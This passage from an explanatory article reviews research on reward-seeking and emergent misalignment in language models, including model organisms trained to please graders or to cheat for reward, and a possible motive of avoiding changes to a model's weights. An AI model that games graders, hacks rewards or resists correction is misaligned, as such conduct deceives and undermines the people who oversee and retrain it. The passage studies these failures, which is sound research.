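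The test also can't show why the model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. These would look much the same in the test but might lead to different behavior elsewhere. Højmark's team also treats reward-seeking as dependent on the situation. A model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

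### Models made misaligned on purpose

Researchers often train a model to have a known fault so that they can study it. They call this a *model organism*, after the mice and flies used in biology. Its main advantage is that they already know what the fault is. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but for the model trained to please users, three of four tests slightly favored the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. In a test of one coding habit, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

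These models are a poor guide to how often a fault arises in ordinary training, or how many arise together. Most of the emergent misalignment studies use thousands of examples with the same flaw, often written by another AI. This pushes the model in one direction, which may make misalignment look more unified than it would be after ordinary training. Ordinary training rewards many things at once and could leave several unrelated faults. Similarly, the earlier mouse experiment with engineered IL11 cells showed what one subclone can do for a tumor, but not how often such subclones evolve in patients.

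Data quality also matters. Betley and colleagues describe a study that used incorrect answers written by people instead of by an AI. The study also found broad misalignment, but the misaligned models tended to be incoherent, so part of the effect may have been a general loss of ability.

Emergent misalignment can also arise without deliberately harmful data. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others in which it followed from cheating for reward in a developer's real training environments. The o3 results are also closer to ordinary training, because the researchers planted beliefs about the grader but did not train the model to care about them. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how much the released model sought reward.
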